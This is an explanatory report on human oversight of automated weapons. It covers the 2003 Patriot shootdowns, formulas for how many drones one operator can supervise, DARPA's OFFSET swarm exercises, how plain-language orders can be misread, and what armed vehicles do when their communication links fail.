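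The battery could query Mode 4, the encrypted form of IFF, but it had not loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted form that all coalition aircraft used. The Tornado's IFF had a fault its crew did not know about, most likely a power failure that triggered no cockpit warning. The inquiry counted the missing Mode 1 codes as a contributory factor, but if the Tornado's whole IFF set had lost power, it could not have answered in Mode 1 either.

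US Central Command also investigated and blamed the transponder. It found no negligence because the crew had followed the rules of engagement, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British inquiry agreed that the crew had obeyed the rules but also faulted the rules themselves, the software criteria, the training and the planning of flight routes. Its broader findings are more useful, because another crew following the same rules with the same settings could have made the same mistake.

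Hawley writes that commanders responded to the loss by putting launchers on standby. The software could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready status. The change was meant to give people a second look.

On 25 March, a Patriot radar illuminated a US F-16, and the pilot fired a missile at the radar. Nobody was hurt, according to Bertuccelli (2004). The Defense Science Board says the Patriot had been mistaken for an enemy missile battery.

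On 2 April, Patriots shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. On Hawley's account, radar interference had created a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director at the battalion ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The director meant only to prepare, but a safeguard added after the first shootdown meant that this order could trigger a launch. The batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired once it was ready.

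The official account differs from Hawley's. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), Central Command said the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. But NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* quotes the investigation's statement that the centre ordered the battery "to launch status". That wording is closer to Hawley's version, and the Post may have paraphrased it too strongly. Hawley also says that an Army board recommended reprimanding the director, while Central Command said no discipline was warranted. Both could be true if senior officers rejected the recommendation.

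The two accounts also differ on what the track was. Central Command said that two batteries and the command centre mistook the jet for a missile. Hawley writes that there was no missile, and that the interceptor's own seeker found the jet while searching for one. If he is right, better identification of aircraft might not have saved White, because the crews may never have known they were firing towards a jet.

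Missing communication links had contributed to the Tornado's loss, but in the F/A-18 case working links helped spread the error. According to Central Command's summary, the batteries' matching reports made everyone more confident that they were seeing the same hostile missile. If interference affected both radars, however, the two reports were not independent.

Other false tracks appeared during the war. In an account kept by the AI Incident Database, a reporter embedded with a Patriot unit describes how a Raytheon technician, who was outside the chain of command, ran into a command post and shouted, "Don't shoot!"

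The Defense Science Board found that the encrypted IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many earlier exercises, and that a Patriot battery could be "very much alone" because links between air-defence systems were missing. It also thought that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks better than a war in which coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties. The two shootdowns amount to one per 20,500 sorties, but they were also 18 per cent of Patriot's 11 engagements. The board recommended fixing the IFF, creating safe return corridors for aircraft and giving operators more control.

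Operators would also need better training to use that control. Hawley writes that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in effect fully automated. After 2003, the Army taught crews to question the system's classifications, but he found in 2017 that training was still too short and that operators changed jobs before becoming proficient.

After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, went further and barred them from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a unit to request approval, so Hawley considers that the restriction effectively took Patriot out of the fight. No more ballistic missiles came, so the restriction was never tested against one.

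### What a network does to rank

Distance used to limit how closely a headquarters could direct a battle, because a general could not see what one launcher crew saw or speak to the crew in time. McGiffin (2024), in *Mission (Command) Complete*, argues that this was why commanders had to pass authority down to leaders near the fighting. A network removes much of this obstacle, so a headquarters hundreds of kilometres away can watch a single track and tell one launcher to fire or hold.

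The network also gives junior users access to weapons they do not command. In the invented case of the truck under the trees, an army officer could use a navy destroyer's missile. The two services have to agree in advance whose approval is needed, and whether the destroyer's captain may refuse if the ship needs the missile for its own defence.

Junior people already hold much responsibility in air defence. When Iran fired missiles at Al Udeid air base in Qatar in June 2025, about 44 US soldiers in two Patriot batteries were responsible for defending the base, which housed Central Command's forward headquarters. The oldest was a 28-year-old captain, according to The War Zone's *Largest Patriot Salvo in U.S. Military History*.

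### Mission command or central control

US doctrine favours mission command, in which a commander explains the aim and leaves subordinates to decide how to achieve it. McGiffin thinks this will have to change, because networks and AI let commanders decide faster without delegating more authority.

The best argument for central control is that a headquarters can know things a battery cannot. It has the flight plans, can compare several sensors, and can stop two units from firing scarce interceptors at the same missile. It can also consider how a mistaken shot would affect an alliance. The Tornado's loss supports this argument, since better contact with headquarters might well have prevented it.

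The strongest argument for mission command starts with how little time there is to decide. If ten missiles arrive within a minute and one officer has to approve every shot, the officer has six seconds for each decision. The operator in the worked example needs 25 seconds just to understand an alert. Crews on the spot may also notice things that never reach the shared picture. Under central control, a headquarters' mistakes also spread to every unit that obeys it, as in the loss of the F/A-18.

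A commander can delegate a task and still keep control of it. Madison, McDowell and colleagues (2025), most of them at the US Army Research Laboratory, describe two briefings that commanders use before an operation. In a confirmation briefing, subordinates restate the mission and the commander's intent. In a back briefing, they explain in detail how they will carry it out, so the commander can correct any misunderstanding before it does harm. A useful back briefing from software in automatic mode would have to show the commander not just its settings but how it classifies difficult cases, such as a friendly jet descending towards the battery without IFF.

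In air defence, it is better to set the conditions centrally and delegate the decision to fire. A headquarters that knows when strike aircraft are due back can order weapons tight along their return route for the 20 minutes when they are expected, and leave crews elsewhere free to defend themselves against missiles. The order has to reach both the crews and the software before the jets arrive, or a launcher in automatic mode may keep applying the old rule.

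A force can also allow more people to stop a shot than to order one. A standing rule could let anyone who sees evidence of a friendly aircraft tell the firing unit directly to halt. Such a rule might have brought an earlier cease-fire in the Gettysburg shootdown. Some of these halts would be mistaken, and in the worked example a halt of more than 20 seconds would let a real missile through. Commanders could limit that risk by making each halt expire after a few seconds unless an officer with engagement authority renews it.

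## How many uncrewed vehicles one person can supervise

A person with the authority to halt an attack must first notice it, and is less likely to do so the more machines they are watching. Ukrainian units operate their drones one at a time. American commanders cannot spare an operator for every drone, according to Defense One's *The Pentagon leans into drone swarms with a $100M challenge*, so the Pentagon wants one person to direct whole groups.

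### The fan-out formula

Fan-out is the number of vehicles one person can supervise before some of them wait for attention. Suppose a drone can patrol unaided for nine minutes before its performance drops too far, and then needs one minute of an operator's attention. Engineers call the nine minutes neglect time (NT) and the one minute interaction time (IT). Each drone takes up one minute in ten, so an operator who goes from one to the next can look after ten:

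fan-out = (NT + IT) / IT = NT/IT + 1 = 9/1 + 1 = 10

*Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, by Olsen and Goodrich, defines fan-out, the number of robots one person can operate at once, as one divided by the share of the person's time that each robot demands. If each robot demands a tenth of that time, the fan-out is ten. The paper uses the term "interaction effort" instead of "interaction time" because most of the work is thinking, and an observer with a stopwatch cannot tell when an operator is thinking about a particular robot.

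The formula assumes that the drones need help one after another. In practice two may need it at once, or the operator may not notice that one of them has a problem. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, therefore add waiting time (WT) to the formula. If each drone waits two minutes per interaction, the fan-out falls from ten to four:

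fan-out = NT / (IT + WT) + 1 = 9 / (1 + 2) + 1 = 4

This result is exact if the operator is also busy for those two minutes, perhaps working out what the drone was doing. If the drone waits unnoticed, the operator is free to attend to other drones and could handle more than four. But each drone then performs below standard for three minutes in every twelve, compared with one in every ten before.

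Cummings and Mitchell tested the idea in a simulation in which one operator supervised four aircraft attacking air defences. Including the time aircraft spent waiting for the operator cut the estimated capacity by up to 67 per cent, mostly because operators had lost track of events and did not realise that an aircraft needed them. The cut was still 36 per cent in a highly automated version, where the operator stepped in only for exceptions. Automation reduces the waiting, but the operator still has to notice the exceptions. Cummings and Mitchell offer their formula as an upper limit, not a prediction.

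Even the first figure of ten drones leaves the operator no time to rest or think ahead. Cummings and Mitchell cite studies in which performance dropped significantly once operators were busy more than 70 per cent of the time. If each drone takes up 10 per cent of the operator's time, seven is a more sensible maximum.

The number also depends on the operator's task. Suppose each drone finds a possible target every nine minutes, and checking it properly takes five. The fan-out is then 9/5 + 1, or 2.8, before accounting for the time drones spend waiting for the operator. The same operator could keep ten drones on patrol but check the attacks of only two, so a claim that one person can "control" ten drones means little unless it specifies the task.

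Designers can increase a robot's neglect time without helping the operator. Olsen and Goodrich note that a slower robot has a longer neglect time because it takes longer to reach its next problem, but it is no more capable. They also imagine a robot that takes its orders in formal logic. It might run for a long time unaided, but writing the orders could take so much effort that the operator gains nothing.

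*Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes fan-out as having no fixed value. In the experiment, 34 people watched seven-second clips of simulated drones in four colours and had to name the colour of the one that vanished partway through. They were less accurate when the number of drones had risen by eight or twelve since the previous clip than when it had stayed the same. Changes of two made little difference. The sample is small, and software could easily report a missing drone, but the result is relevant to battle because the number of vehicles can jump when a second wave launches.

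### Giving orders to a group

Swarm control avoids the limit by letting the operator assign a task, such as searching a building, to a group of vehicles, while software divides the work among them. If an order takes one minute whether it goes to one drone or ten, an operator who can handle ten single drones can handle ten groups of ten, or 100 drones. Each drone then gets an average of six seconds of the operator's attention every ten minutes.

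The simplest way for the software to divide the work is to pick the nearest vehicles with the right equipment and send each a route. *Ergodic Specifications for Flexible Swarm Control* (2020) describes a method with no central planner. The user marks the areas that matter most, and each drone keeps adjusting its path so that the time the group spends in each area matches the user's priorities. The drones coordinate by radio, so the user does not need to direct each one.

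In exchange, the operator gives up knowledge of the individual vehicles. The operator knows that a group is searching a building, but not necessarily which drone is at which window or why the software chose it. A display can show these details for one vehicle at a time, but nobody can read them for 100 vehicles in a minute. The reasons are harder to show than the positions because they may depend on a calculation that weighed every vehicle's battery, camera and distance. An operator who doesn't know why a drone is approaching a house can't easily tell whether that is a mistake.

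### The OFFSET field exercises

The best evidence on real swarms comes from OFFSET, a programme run by the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA. *OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics (OFFSET)* (Chung, 2021), a briefing by the programme's manager, describes plans for swarms of 50, then 100, then 250 air and ground vehicles. In the final scenario, the swarm would seize about eight city blocks in four to six hours. DARPA planned six field exercises at mock towns on military bases and cancelled the fifth.

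A team led by Raytheon BBN and another led by Northrop Grumman built swarms. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023), in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, report on the Raytheon team's work in the last exercise, at Fort Campbell in November 2021, and conclude that one person can supervise such a swarm.

The vehicles were small commercial drones and rovers costing about $750 to $3,900 each. A swarm commander worked in a room without a view of the town, wearing a virtual-reality headset that showed a model of it. Before each mission, the team wrote a plan in phases. The commander started each phase and then issued further orders, called tactics, from a menu. For a tactic such as "Surveil", the commander could name the vehicles or let the software choose them.

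The team completed twenty shifts, and the researchers collected data in twelve of them. Eight of those twelve took place in the mock town. The other four took place in a hotel conference room because of rain, and used only simulated vehicles. Shifts lasted from 1 to 3.5 hours. The two commanders were developers of the system who had worked on the project since 2017.

In the shifts the researchers measured, no commander working alone deployed 100 real vehicles, so how many one person handled is less clear than the paper's title suggests. On 16 November, one commander deployed 103 different vehicles, but the team had only 91 real ones in place that day and added 30 simulated ones. The team planned to use 118 real vehicles the next day, but network failures kept nearly all of them on the ground, and it restarted with 81. The largest swarm, of 140 real and 50 simulated vehicles, had two commanders,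 who together deployed 110.

Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds* states that the project deployed up to 250 vehicles at once. *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (2023) also gives 250 as the number of vehicles the system was designed for. The largest swarm that Adams and colleagues describe had fewer than 250 vehicles.

The "single human" figure also excludes support staff. Other people watched for safety hazards, changed batteries that lasted 10 to 20 minutes, and ran the software that passed on the commander's orders. One person walked through the launch area with a Bluetooth device to revive drones knocked out in the scenario. A fielded swarm might automate some of these jobs, but a force that planned for one person per 100 drones would leave out most of the team.

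### How hard the commanders worked

The researchers measured workload with a microphone, a noise meter and a chest strap that recorded heart rate, breathing and posture. Every five seconds, software combined the readings into a score from 0 to 100 and counted 60 or more as overload. About every ten minutes, the commanders also rated their own workload, stress and fatigue.

The paper's abstract says that the estimates crossed the overload threshold "frequently", yet its results show overload in 377 of 12,181 readings, or 3.1 per cent. (The paper prints 3.2, apparently because it divided by the number of normal readings.) At five seconds each, the overload readings add up to about 31 minutes in almost 17 hours. The two statements are compatible because overload occurred in eight of the twelve shifts, mostly in short bursts. The longest lasted four minutes and 15 seconds.

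The average also includes quiet periods, such as the long waits for the network to restart. On 16 November, when visitors came to watch and the team launched as many vehicles as it could, 16 per cent of the readings in the first 35 minutes showed overload. For someone supervising weapons, how often they are overloaded in the busiest half-hour matters more than the average over a fortnight.

The number of vehicles does not explain which shifts were hardest. The shares in the table are calculated from the paper's counts.

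| Shift | Vehicles | Readings in overload |
|---|---|---|
| 11 November, 3 p.m. | 26 simulated | 9.5% |
| 14 November | About 90 real, plus simulated ones | 0.5% |
| 16 November | 91 real, later 30 simulated as well | 7.7% |
| 17 November, noon | At different times, 81 real and up to 125 simulated | 6.1% |
| 18 November, afternoon | 140 real and 50 simulated, two commanders | 0% for the one measured |

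The highest share came with only 26 simulated vehicles in a hotel. The same commander had about 90 real vehicles on the 14th and was almost never overloaded.

Overload rose when the commander had to manage vehicles individually again. On the 16th, drones blocked one another above the launch area, and the commander issued new orders to free them. DARPA had kept that area small to make the teams solve such problems. The commander then had to work out which returning drones had finished their tasks and which had been knocked out in the scenario. The longest overload of that shift lasted three minutes and 35 seconds, during a similar count of what was still working.

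The longest came on the 17th, as the commander tried to issue orders through a system that kept failing. Later in that shift, drones began falling in gusts of 28 miles per hour. The commander had no up-to-date positions and could not order the other drones home until the data returned.

One commander described feeling "red lined" when he could not trust the software to choose vehicles. It would assign real and simulated drones alike, and launching a real one by mistake at that point could have endangered the safety crew, so he had to pick out the simulated ones by hand. On another occasion, he said they were "flying blind" because the positions on his display were at least half a minute old.

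These cases suggest a weakness in swarm control. The commander can supervise 100 vehicles while the software handles the details, but when the software fails, the commander has more vehicles than one person can control individually.

On the 18th, two commanders split the town between them. One said that sharing the work had lowered his workload, but the other felt busier, partly because he had to work out whether events near the boundary resulted from his own orders or his colleague's.

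The workload scores are rough. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the researchers estimated visual workload with an average from a model of one person supervising a single aircraft. One of the commanders considered visual work the largest part of the job, and a constant average cannot show its peaks. The noise meter failed in every shift. Stress raised the commanders' heart rates, which made the software overestimate their physical effort. Because the errors run in both directions, the true share of overload could be higher or lower than 3 per cent.

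### What the exercises did not test

The exercises tested whether a trained commander could launch a large mixed swarm, keep it busy and complete missions in bad weather with unreliable communications. That was a considerable achievement, and the exercises included drone crashes, which are rare in laboratory studies.

Adams and colleagues did not test whether the commander could have caught a wrongful attack. Printed tags stood in for fighters, bombs and civilians. A drone's camera read each tag, and the software looked up what it represented. A drone that reads a tag correctly cannot mistake a farmer for a fighter, which is the kind of mistake a human supervisor is supposed to catch. The researchers acknowledge that a system which had to recognise real objects might make more errors and increase the commander's workload.

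The commander also had little independent evidence to check against. In earlier exercises, the team had found live video of little use outdoors because the images were poor and the network was slow. Inside buildings, the vehicles had no connection. The commander therefore saw an icon for a hostile person, placed on the map by the same software that had identified the tag.

Even with good video, a commander might not see a mistake in time. Suppose the commander looks at each of ten groups for one minute in every ten, and a drone starts towards the wrong house 30 seconds before it acts. The chance that the commander looks at that group at any point during those 30 seconds is (60 + 30)/600, or 15 per cent, and in some of those cases only a few seconds would remain. An alarm could alert the commander to the drone, but only if the software had detected its own mistake.

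A better test would include deliberate errors. The organisers could swap some tags so that the software labelled a civilian as hostile, give the commander a second source that identified the person correctly, and count how many of the mistaken attacks the commander stopped. They could repeat this with 10, 50 and 100 vehicles. The number of vehicles at which the commander began to miss mistaken attacks would be a fan-out for supervising the use of force, and it would probably be well below 100.

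### Current programmes

In January 2026 the Pentagon announced the Orchestrator Prize Challenge, which offers vendors up to $100 million for software that lets one commander direct drones from different makers. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan wanted troops to command in "plain language that expresses desired effects, constraints, timing, and priorities", without clicking through menus. In one earlier Navy trial, according to Defense One, about a dozen autonomous boats performed very simple manoeuvres, and in another, drones flew in choreographed patterns. A large formation following a script is weak evidence that one person can supervise many vehicles, because the operator has few decisions to make. A convincing result for Orchestrator would show how often the software did what the commander meant when the situation changed.

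Donovan led the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), which runs the challenge with the Navy and the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for buying commercial technology. The DAWG succeeded Replicator, which aimed to buy thousands of small drones quickly but missed its main delivery goal. The Pentagon requested $54.6 billion for the group for fiscal 2027, compared with $225.9 million the year before, according to DefenseScoop's *Southcom creates new Autonomous Warfare Command to build up its drone prowess* (2026). The requested amount, which is not yet available to spend, is about 240 times the previous year's figure.

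The group's next director, Major General Steven Marks, told senators in March 2026 that it was testing the technology to find its limits. In his written statement, *On the American Small Drone Industrial Base*, Marks (2026) says that the group relies on "hand-selected" experts. Experts are good at finding faults early, but ordinary troops may not perform as well, just as a soldier with a few weeks' training may not have matched OFFSET's developer-commanders. Marks writes at length about buying and fielding drones quickly but does not address how many of them one person should supervise.

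Donovan has since taken over US Southern Command, where he is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to use air, surface and underwater drones against drug trafficking in the Caribbean and Latin America. A spokesperson did not tell DefenseScoop when it would be fully operational. US forces there have already carried out many deadly strikes on boats that they allege were carrying drugs. One operator might well follow 20 boats with drones, but deciding whether a boat is smuggling drugs or fishing takes much longer. If the drones carry weapons, the command will therefore need a separate, lower limit per operator for attacks.

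Pilots are also due to direct uncrewed jets called Collaborative Combat Aircraft, which the US Air Force is developing to fly with crewed fighters. A pilot has less attention to spare than an operator at a desk. If flying and fighting take up 70 per cent of the pilot's attention, and each uncrewed jet needs 10 per cent, the pilot can direct three. If an enemy missile raises the share for flying and fighting to 90 per cent, the pilot can direct only one, although the other two may need new orders at that moment. The jets therefore need a safe task to fall back on when the pilot is busy, as they do when they lose their connection.

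### One spoken order, twelve vehicles

OFFSET's menus were slow, but their commands had defined meanings. Giving orders in plain language is quicker but leaves more to interpretation. Suppose a commander has four aerial drones, four ground vehicles and four boats near a river, some armed, and tells them, "Cover the bridge and stop anything crossing until the convoy's through."

| Words | What the commander means | Another reasonable reading |
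|---|---|---|
| "Cover the bridge" | Watch it | Aim weapons at it |
| "Stop" | Block the way | Fire at it |
| "Anything crossing" | Other vehicles on the bridge | Boats passing underneath as well |
| "Until the convoy's through" | Until the last truck is over the bridge | Until the convoy has left the town |

An order containing four phrases with two readings each can be read in 16 ways, only one of which the commander means. If the software interprets each phrase correctly 95 per cent of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it gets the whole order right about 81 per cent of the time (0.95⁴) and misreads nearly one order in five. Some misreadings would be harmless, such as one that leaves a roadblock up too long. But if the software gets "stop" wrong, the armed vehicles may fire on a civilian car.

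A soldier who received this order might ask about the ferry, or see that the others were building a roadblock and realise that nobody was meant to shoot. In a fleet, one program may translate the order for all twelve vehicles. If it misreads the order, they all make the same mistake, and nothing on the commander's screen looks out of place because they behave consistently. If each maker's software interprets the order separately, the drones may watch the bridge while the ground vehicles take aim at it. The commander is then more likely to notice the problem, but has to find out which vehicles have the order wrong.

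The software could restate the order before acting on it, as a subordinate does in a back briefing. Repeating the commander's own words would leave every ambiguity in place, so the software would have to state the details concretely: the drones watch, the ground vehicles block the road to everyone except the convoy, the boats stay where they are, nobody fires, and the order ends when the last truck reaches the far bank.

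If reading and confirming an order adds 30 seconds to a one-minute interaction, the fan-out falls from ten groups to 9/1.5 + 1, or seven. With ten drones in each group, one person could supervise 70 drones instead of 100. A force could recover some of that loss by requiring confirmation only for orders to armed vehicles, but it would have to identify those vehicles by what they carry. If the software decided from the wording whether an order allowed firing, a misread "stop" could skip the confirmation too.

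## What happens when the connection fails

A commander can correct a misread order only if the correction reaches the vehicles. Plans for networked forces tend to assume that it will get through. Lieutenant General Dennis Crall, then the senior network officer on the US Joint Staff, warned that CJADC2 "rides on a network that most would agree today is somewhat fragile", according to C4ISRNET's *Is the Pentagon’s ‘fragile’ network ready*.

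### How links fail

A jammer transmits noise on the frequencies a vehicle uses to receive orders. Jammers near the target have an advantage, because a radio signal weakens with the square of the distance. If the operator is 10 kilometres from a drone and the jammer is 1 kilometre from it, the jammer can match the operator's signal with a hundredth of the power. The link is therefore often weakest at the end of an attack, when the operator has the last chance to call it off.

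Links also fail without jamming. A drone may descend behind a hill that blocks the signal, a boat may sail out of range, or an enemy may destroy the aircraft that relays the signal. The Hornet, a Ukrainian attack drone with a satellite terminal, can lose contact in a steep dive, according to El HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo*. A ship may also switch off its transmitters to keep an enemy from locating it by its signals.

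A vehicle's software often cannot tell why its connection has failed. In October 2026, the US Navy sent an uncrewed vessel to sea with a carrier strike group for the first time. Shephard's *Who commands the uncrewed systems when the mothership goes down?* asks what happens if the controlling ship is lost. A second ship could take over, but the vessel receives no signal whether the first ship has sunk, is being jammed or is keeping radio silence. If control passes after one minute, both ships' crews may believe they are in command, but waiting an hour leaves nobody in control of the vessel in the meantime.

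### Links that work too slowly

Even a working link can carry too little data or deliver it too late. If a pilot's video is half a second old and the drone flies at 30 metres per second, the drone is 15 metres beyond the position on the screen.

Sharing a link among several vehicles can make the delay much longer. Suppose ten boats each send 4 megabits of video per second over a link that carries 20 megabits per second in total. If the system queues the video instead of discarding some of it, after 20 seconds the operators are watching video that is ten seconds old. In those ten seconds, a boat moving at 15 metres per second travels 150 metres. An operator can still send a stop order, but the video may not yet show any reason to send it.

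The US Navy ran into network limits in April 2025, when it tested uncrewed boats and flying drones together in California. According to a Navy safety report quoted in Jeans (2026), *Exclusive-Starlink outage hit drone tests, exposing Pentagon’s growing reliance on SpaceX*, reliance on Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, "exposed limitations under multiple-vehicle load". In the report, the Navy also faulted radios from Silvus and a network system from Viasat, so more satellite capacity alone might not have solved the problem.

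### Outages in Ukraine and off California

On the evening of 24 July 2025, Starlink stopped working along the entire Ukrainian front. Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's drone forces, reported the failure at 10:41 p.m. and said service had returned by about 1:05 a.m., according to Reuters' *Ukraine says Starlinks global outage hit its military communications*. Crews flew combat missions without video and used strike drones for reconnaissance. *Starlink back online overnight* (Protz, 2025) reports that Starlink's vice president Michael Nicolls blamed a failure of internal software. A supplier can also withhold service deliberately. That September, the service failed along the front again at 7:28 a.m. and began to recover at 8:02, according to The Insider's *Starlink outage along front lines disrupts Ukrainian military operations*.

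Oleksandr Dmitriev, who founded a system that collects video from thousands of Ukrainian drone crews, told Reuters that without the internet the ability to fight is "practically gone". Brovdi's account suggests this is too strong for the force as a whole, since some missions went ahead. But a crew attacking without video is much less likely to notice that it has the wrong target.

In August 2025, a global Starlink outage cut off two dozen uncrewed US Navy boats during a test off California, leaving them adrift for almost an hour. Intermittent connection problems had disrupted another series of tests in the preceding weeks. The Navy and SpaceX did not respond to Jeans, and the Pentagon did not answer questions about the test. Its chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, said only that the department uses "multiple, robust, resilient systems" for its network. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute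 argued that a cheap service available almost everywhere is worth the risk of an outage. That is reasonable if the boats do something safe when they lose contact, but drifting for an hour would be far more dangerous near an enemy coast.

### What a vehicle does without its operator

Before a mission, engineers or operators program a lost-link behaviour, which the vehicle follows if it loses contact with its operator. Five such behaviours are common.

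| Behaviour | What people still control | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Hold position | They can take over again if contact returns | The vehicle runs out of fuel, blocks other traffic or becomes an easy target |
| Return to base | They chose the route beforehand | Friendly air defences mistake it for an enemy, or the enemy follows it home |
| Land or stop | They ruled out any further attack | It comes down among civilians or in enemy hands |
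| Continue the mission | They wrote the plan and its limits | The situation has changed since |
| Complete an approved attack | They chose the target | Nobody can call the attack off |

Stopping can be dangerous at sea, even if it seems like the safest choice. During a Navy test off California in July 2025, one drone boat stalled unexpectedly. Videos obtained by Reuters show that while officials tried to fix a software fault, a second boat hit the stalled one, vaulted over its deck and landed back in the water. Saronic built one of the boats and BlackSea Technologies built the other. A few weeks earlier, another BlackSea vessel suddenly accelerated while under tow and capsized the support boat towing it, throwing the support boat's captain into the water. Rescuers pulled him out, and he declined medical attention.

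A person with direct knowledge of both accidents blamed software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and the separate software that steered them. A better satellite link would not fix communication failures inside the boat. The Navy and both builders declined to comment. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied control software for some of the vessels. L3Harris said it stood behind its product, and neither the company nor the Pentagon confirmed that the accidents led to the pause.

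To return home, a vehicle has to know where it is, but jammers often block satellite navigation as well as the operator's link. IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine’s Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming* describes a drone from the company KrattWorks that finds its position by comparing its camera's view with stored satellite images. When jamming blocks satellite navigation, the drone's software can either turn it back or fly it on through the jamming until the signal returns. *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery* (Murdoch, 2026) reports that Russia uses a similar method in its long-range Geran drones. This method helps a drone navigate but gives an operator no way to stop it.

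### Recalling twenty vehicles

Suppose a commander has sent out 20 armed vehicles and learns that the target is a hospital. A stop order has a 95 per cent chance of reaching each vehicle. If each failure is independent of the others, the chance that the order reaches all 20 is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36, or 36 per cent.

On average only one vehicle misses the order, but one may be enough to destroy the hospital. Sending the order twice raises each vehicle's chance of receiving it to 99.75 per cent, and the chance that all 20 receive it to about 95 per cent. Repeating an order takes little effort, so independent failures are fairly easy to overcome.

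In practice, connection failures often share a cause, as when one outage cut off two dozen Navy boats. In every row of the table, each vehicle has a 95 per cent chance of receiving the order, but the pattern of failures differs between rows.

| Pattern of failures | Order reaches all 20 | Order reaches none |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 36% | Almost never |
| One outage cuts off all 20 together, 5% of the time | 95% | 5% |
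| A hill always hides exactly one vehicle, each in turn | 0% | 0% |

The independent figure understates the chance of reaching every vehicle in the second row and overstates it in the third. It also doesn't show the second row's worst outcome, in which all 20 vehicles continue the attack. If the outage that causes this lasts an hour, repeating the order for ten minutes will not help.

An average can also obscure when failures occur. Suppose an order reaches each vehicle 99 per cent of the time in quiet periods and 50 per cent under jamming, and the enemy jams for 8 per cent of the mission. The average is still about 95 per cent. If failures within each period are independent, an order sent at a random moment reaches all 20 vehicles about 75 per cent of the time, but an order sent during jamming reaches them all about once in a million attempts. Commanders are likely to need a recall during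 a fight, when the enemy is also likely to be jamming.

The commander also needs to know which vehicles have received the order to stop attacking. If the order and the confirmation each have a 95 per cent chance of getting through, on average 5 per cent of vehicles will miss the order and another 4.75 per cent (0.95 × 0.05) will receive it but have their confirmation lost. About half of the vehicles the commander doesn't hear from will therefore have received the order, but the commander cannot tell them from the ones still attacking.

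### Limits set before contact is lost

People can exercise some control in advance by limiting where and for how long a weapon may attack, and what type of target it may hit. Suppose software searches 100 square kilometres for missile launchers, 20 civilian trucks enter the area each hour, and the software mistakes one truck in 100 for a launcher. It would then misidentify one truck every five hours on average.

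| Limit | Trucks encountered | Chance of at least one mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Whole area, five hours | 100 | 63% |
| Whole area, one hour | 20 | 18% |
| A quarter of the area, one hour | 5 | 5% |

The last row assumes that a quarter of the area has a quarter of the traffic. The software is equally accurate in all three rows, so the reduction in risk comes entirely from choices a commander made before launch. Those choices are hard to make well if nobody knows how many trucks use the roads.

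An area limit also depends on accurate navigation. If a drone without satellite signals drifts by 2 per cent of the distance it has flown, it may be 4 kilometres off course after 200 kilometres. An expert quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* warns that an error on an autonomous flight of that length could endanger civilians or friendly troops.

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires a weapon to complete an attack within the time and area its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must end the attack or get further input from an operator. Without a link, it can't get that input, so it must end the attack.

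The Department of Defense's 2012 version of the directive dealt with lost links more directly. If a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed vehicle lost contact, it was not to choose and attack targets that an operator had not already selected. The 2023 version omits this rule, but that may matter little because the directive still defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one meant to attack only targets an operator has selected. An operator can select a particular formation of tanks, but not every tank of a certain model. A weapon designed to start choosing its own targets when its link drops would count as autonomous. Outside a few exempt uses, three senior officials would have to approve it before development and again before fielding, unless the deputy secretary waived the review.

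Some defensive weapons are exempt from this review if their design lets operators intervene. Because the condition applies only to the design, a weapon keeps its exemption even when jamming prevents the operator from intervening.

### Permission that expires

A force can also make a weapon's permission to attack expire unless an operator keeps renewing it. This reverses control by negation, because the weapon must now stop if it receives no messages. For example, the operator's system might send a renewal every ten seconds, with permission lapsing after three misses in a row. If 20 vehicles were jammed, they would all lose permission within about 30 seconds, even if no stop order reached them. If each renewal had an independent 5 per cent chance of failing, a vehicle would lose permission by accident only about once a day.

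The drawback is that an enemy can stop the attack by jamming the renewals. Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher writing for West Point's Modern War Institute, answers this objection in a proposal for weapons that lose permissions as their links and sensors degrade. Under his proposal, a jammed weapon could still navigate, keep a target in view or relay data, and could attack some types of target if several independent onboard sensors agreed. Jamming would therefore protect the enemy less, but targets of other types would still be safe while it lasted.

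Oktenli is more concerned with how a weapon regains permission to fire. If one clear signal restores it, an enemy could influence when the weapon may fire by jamming in pulses. He would withdraw permission at once but restore it only after the data has stayed good for some time, an independent source has confirmed the data, or an operator has given new input. The waiting time would vary, since a ship under missile attack can't wait as long as a drone circling near a village. He offers no test results, and a rule that works against random interference might fail against an enemy who has learned its timing.

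### Onboard guidance in Ukraine

In Ukraine, both sides have responded to jamming by having onboard software fly the drone through the last part of an attack. With a function called target lock, the pilot marks a target on the video, and the software keeps the camera on it and steers. If jamming cuts the link, the drone flies on and hits the marked object. According to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, the developers of Russia's Tyuvik drone describe a similar process, in which an operator picks the target and the drone strikes it autonomously.

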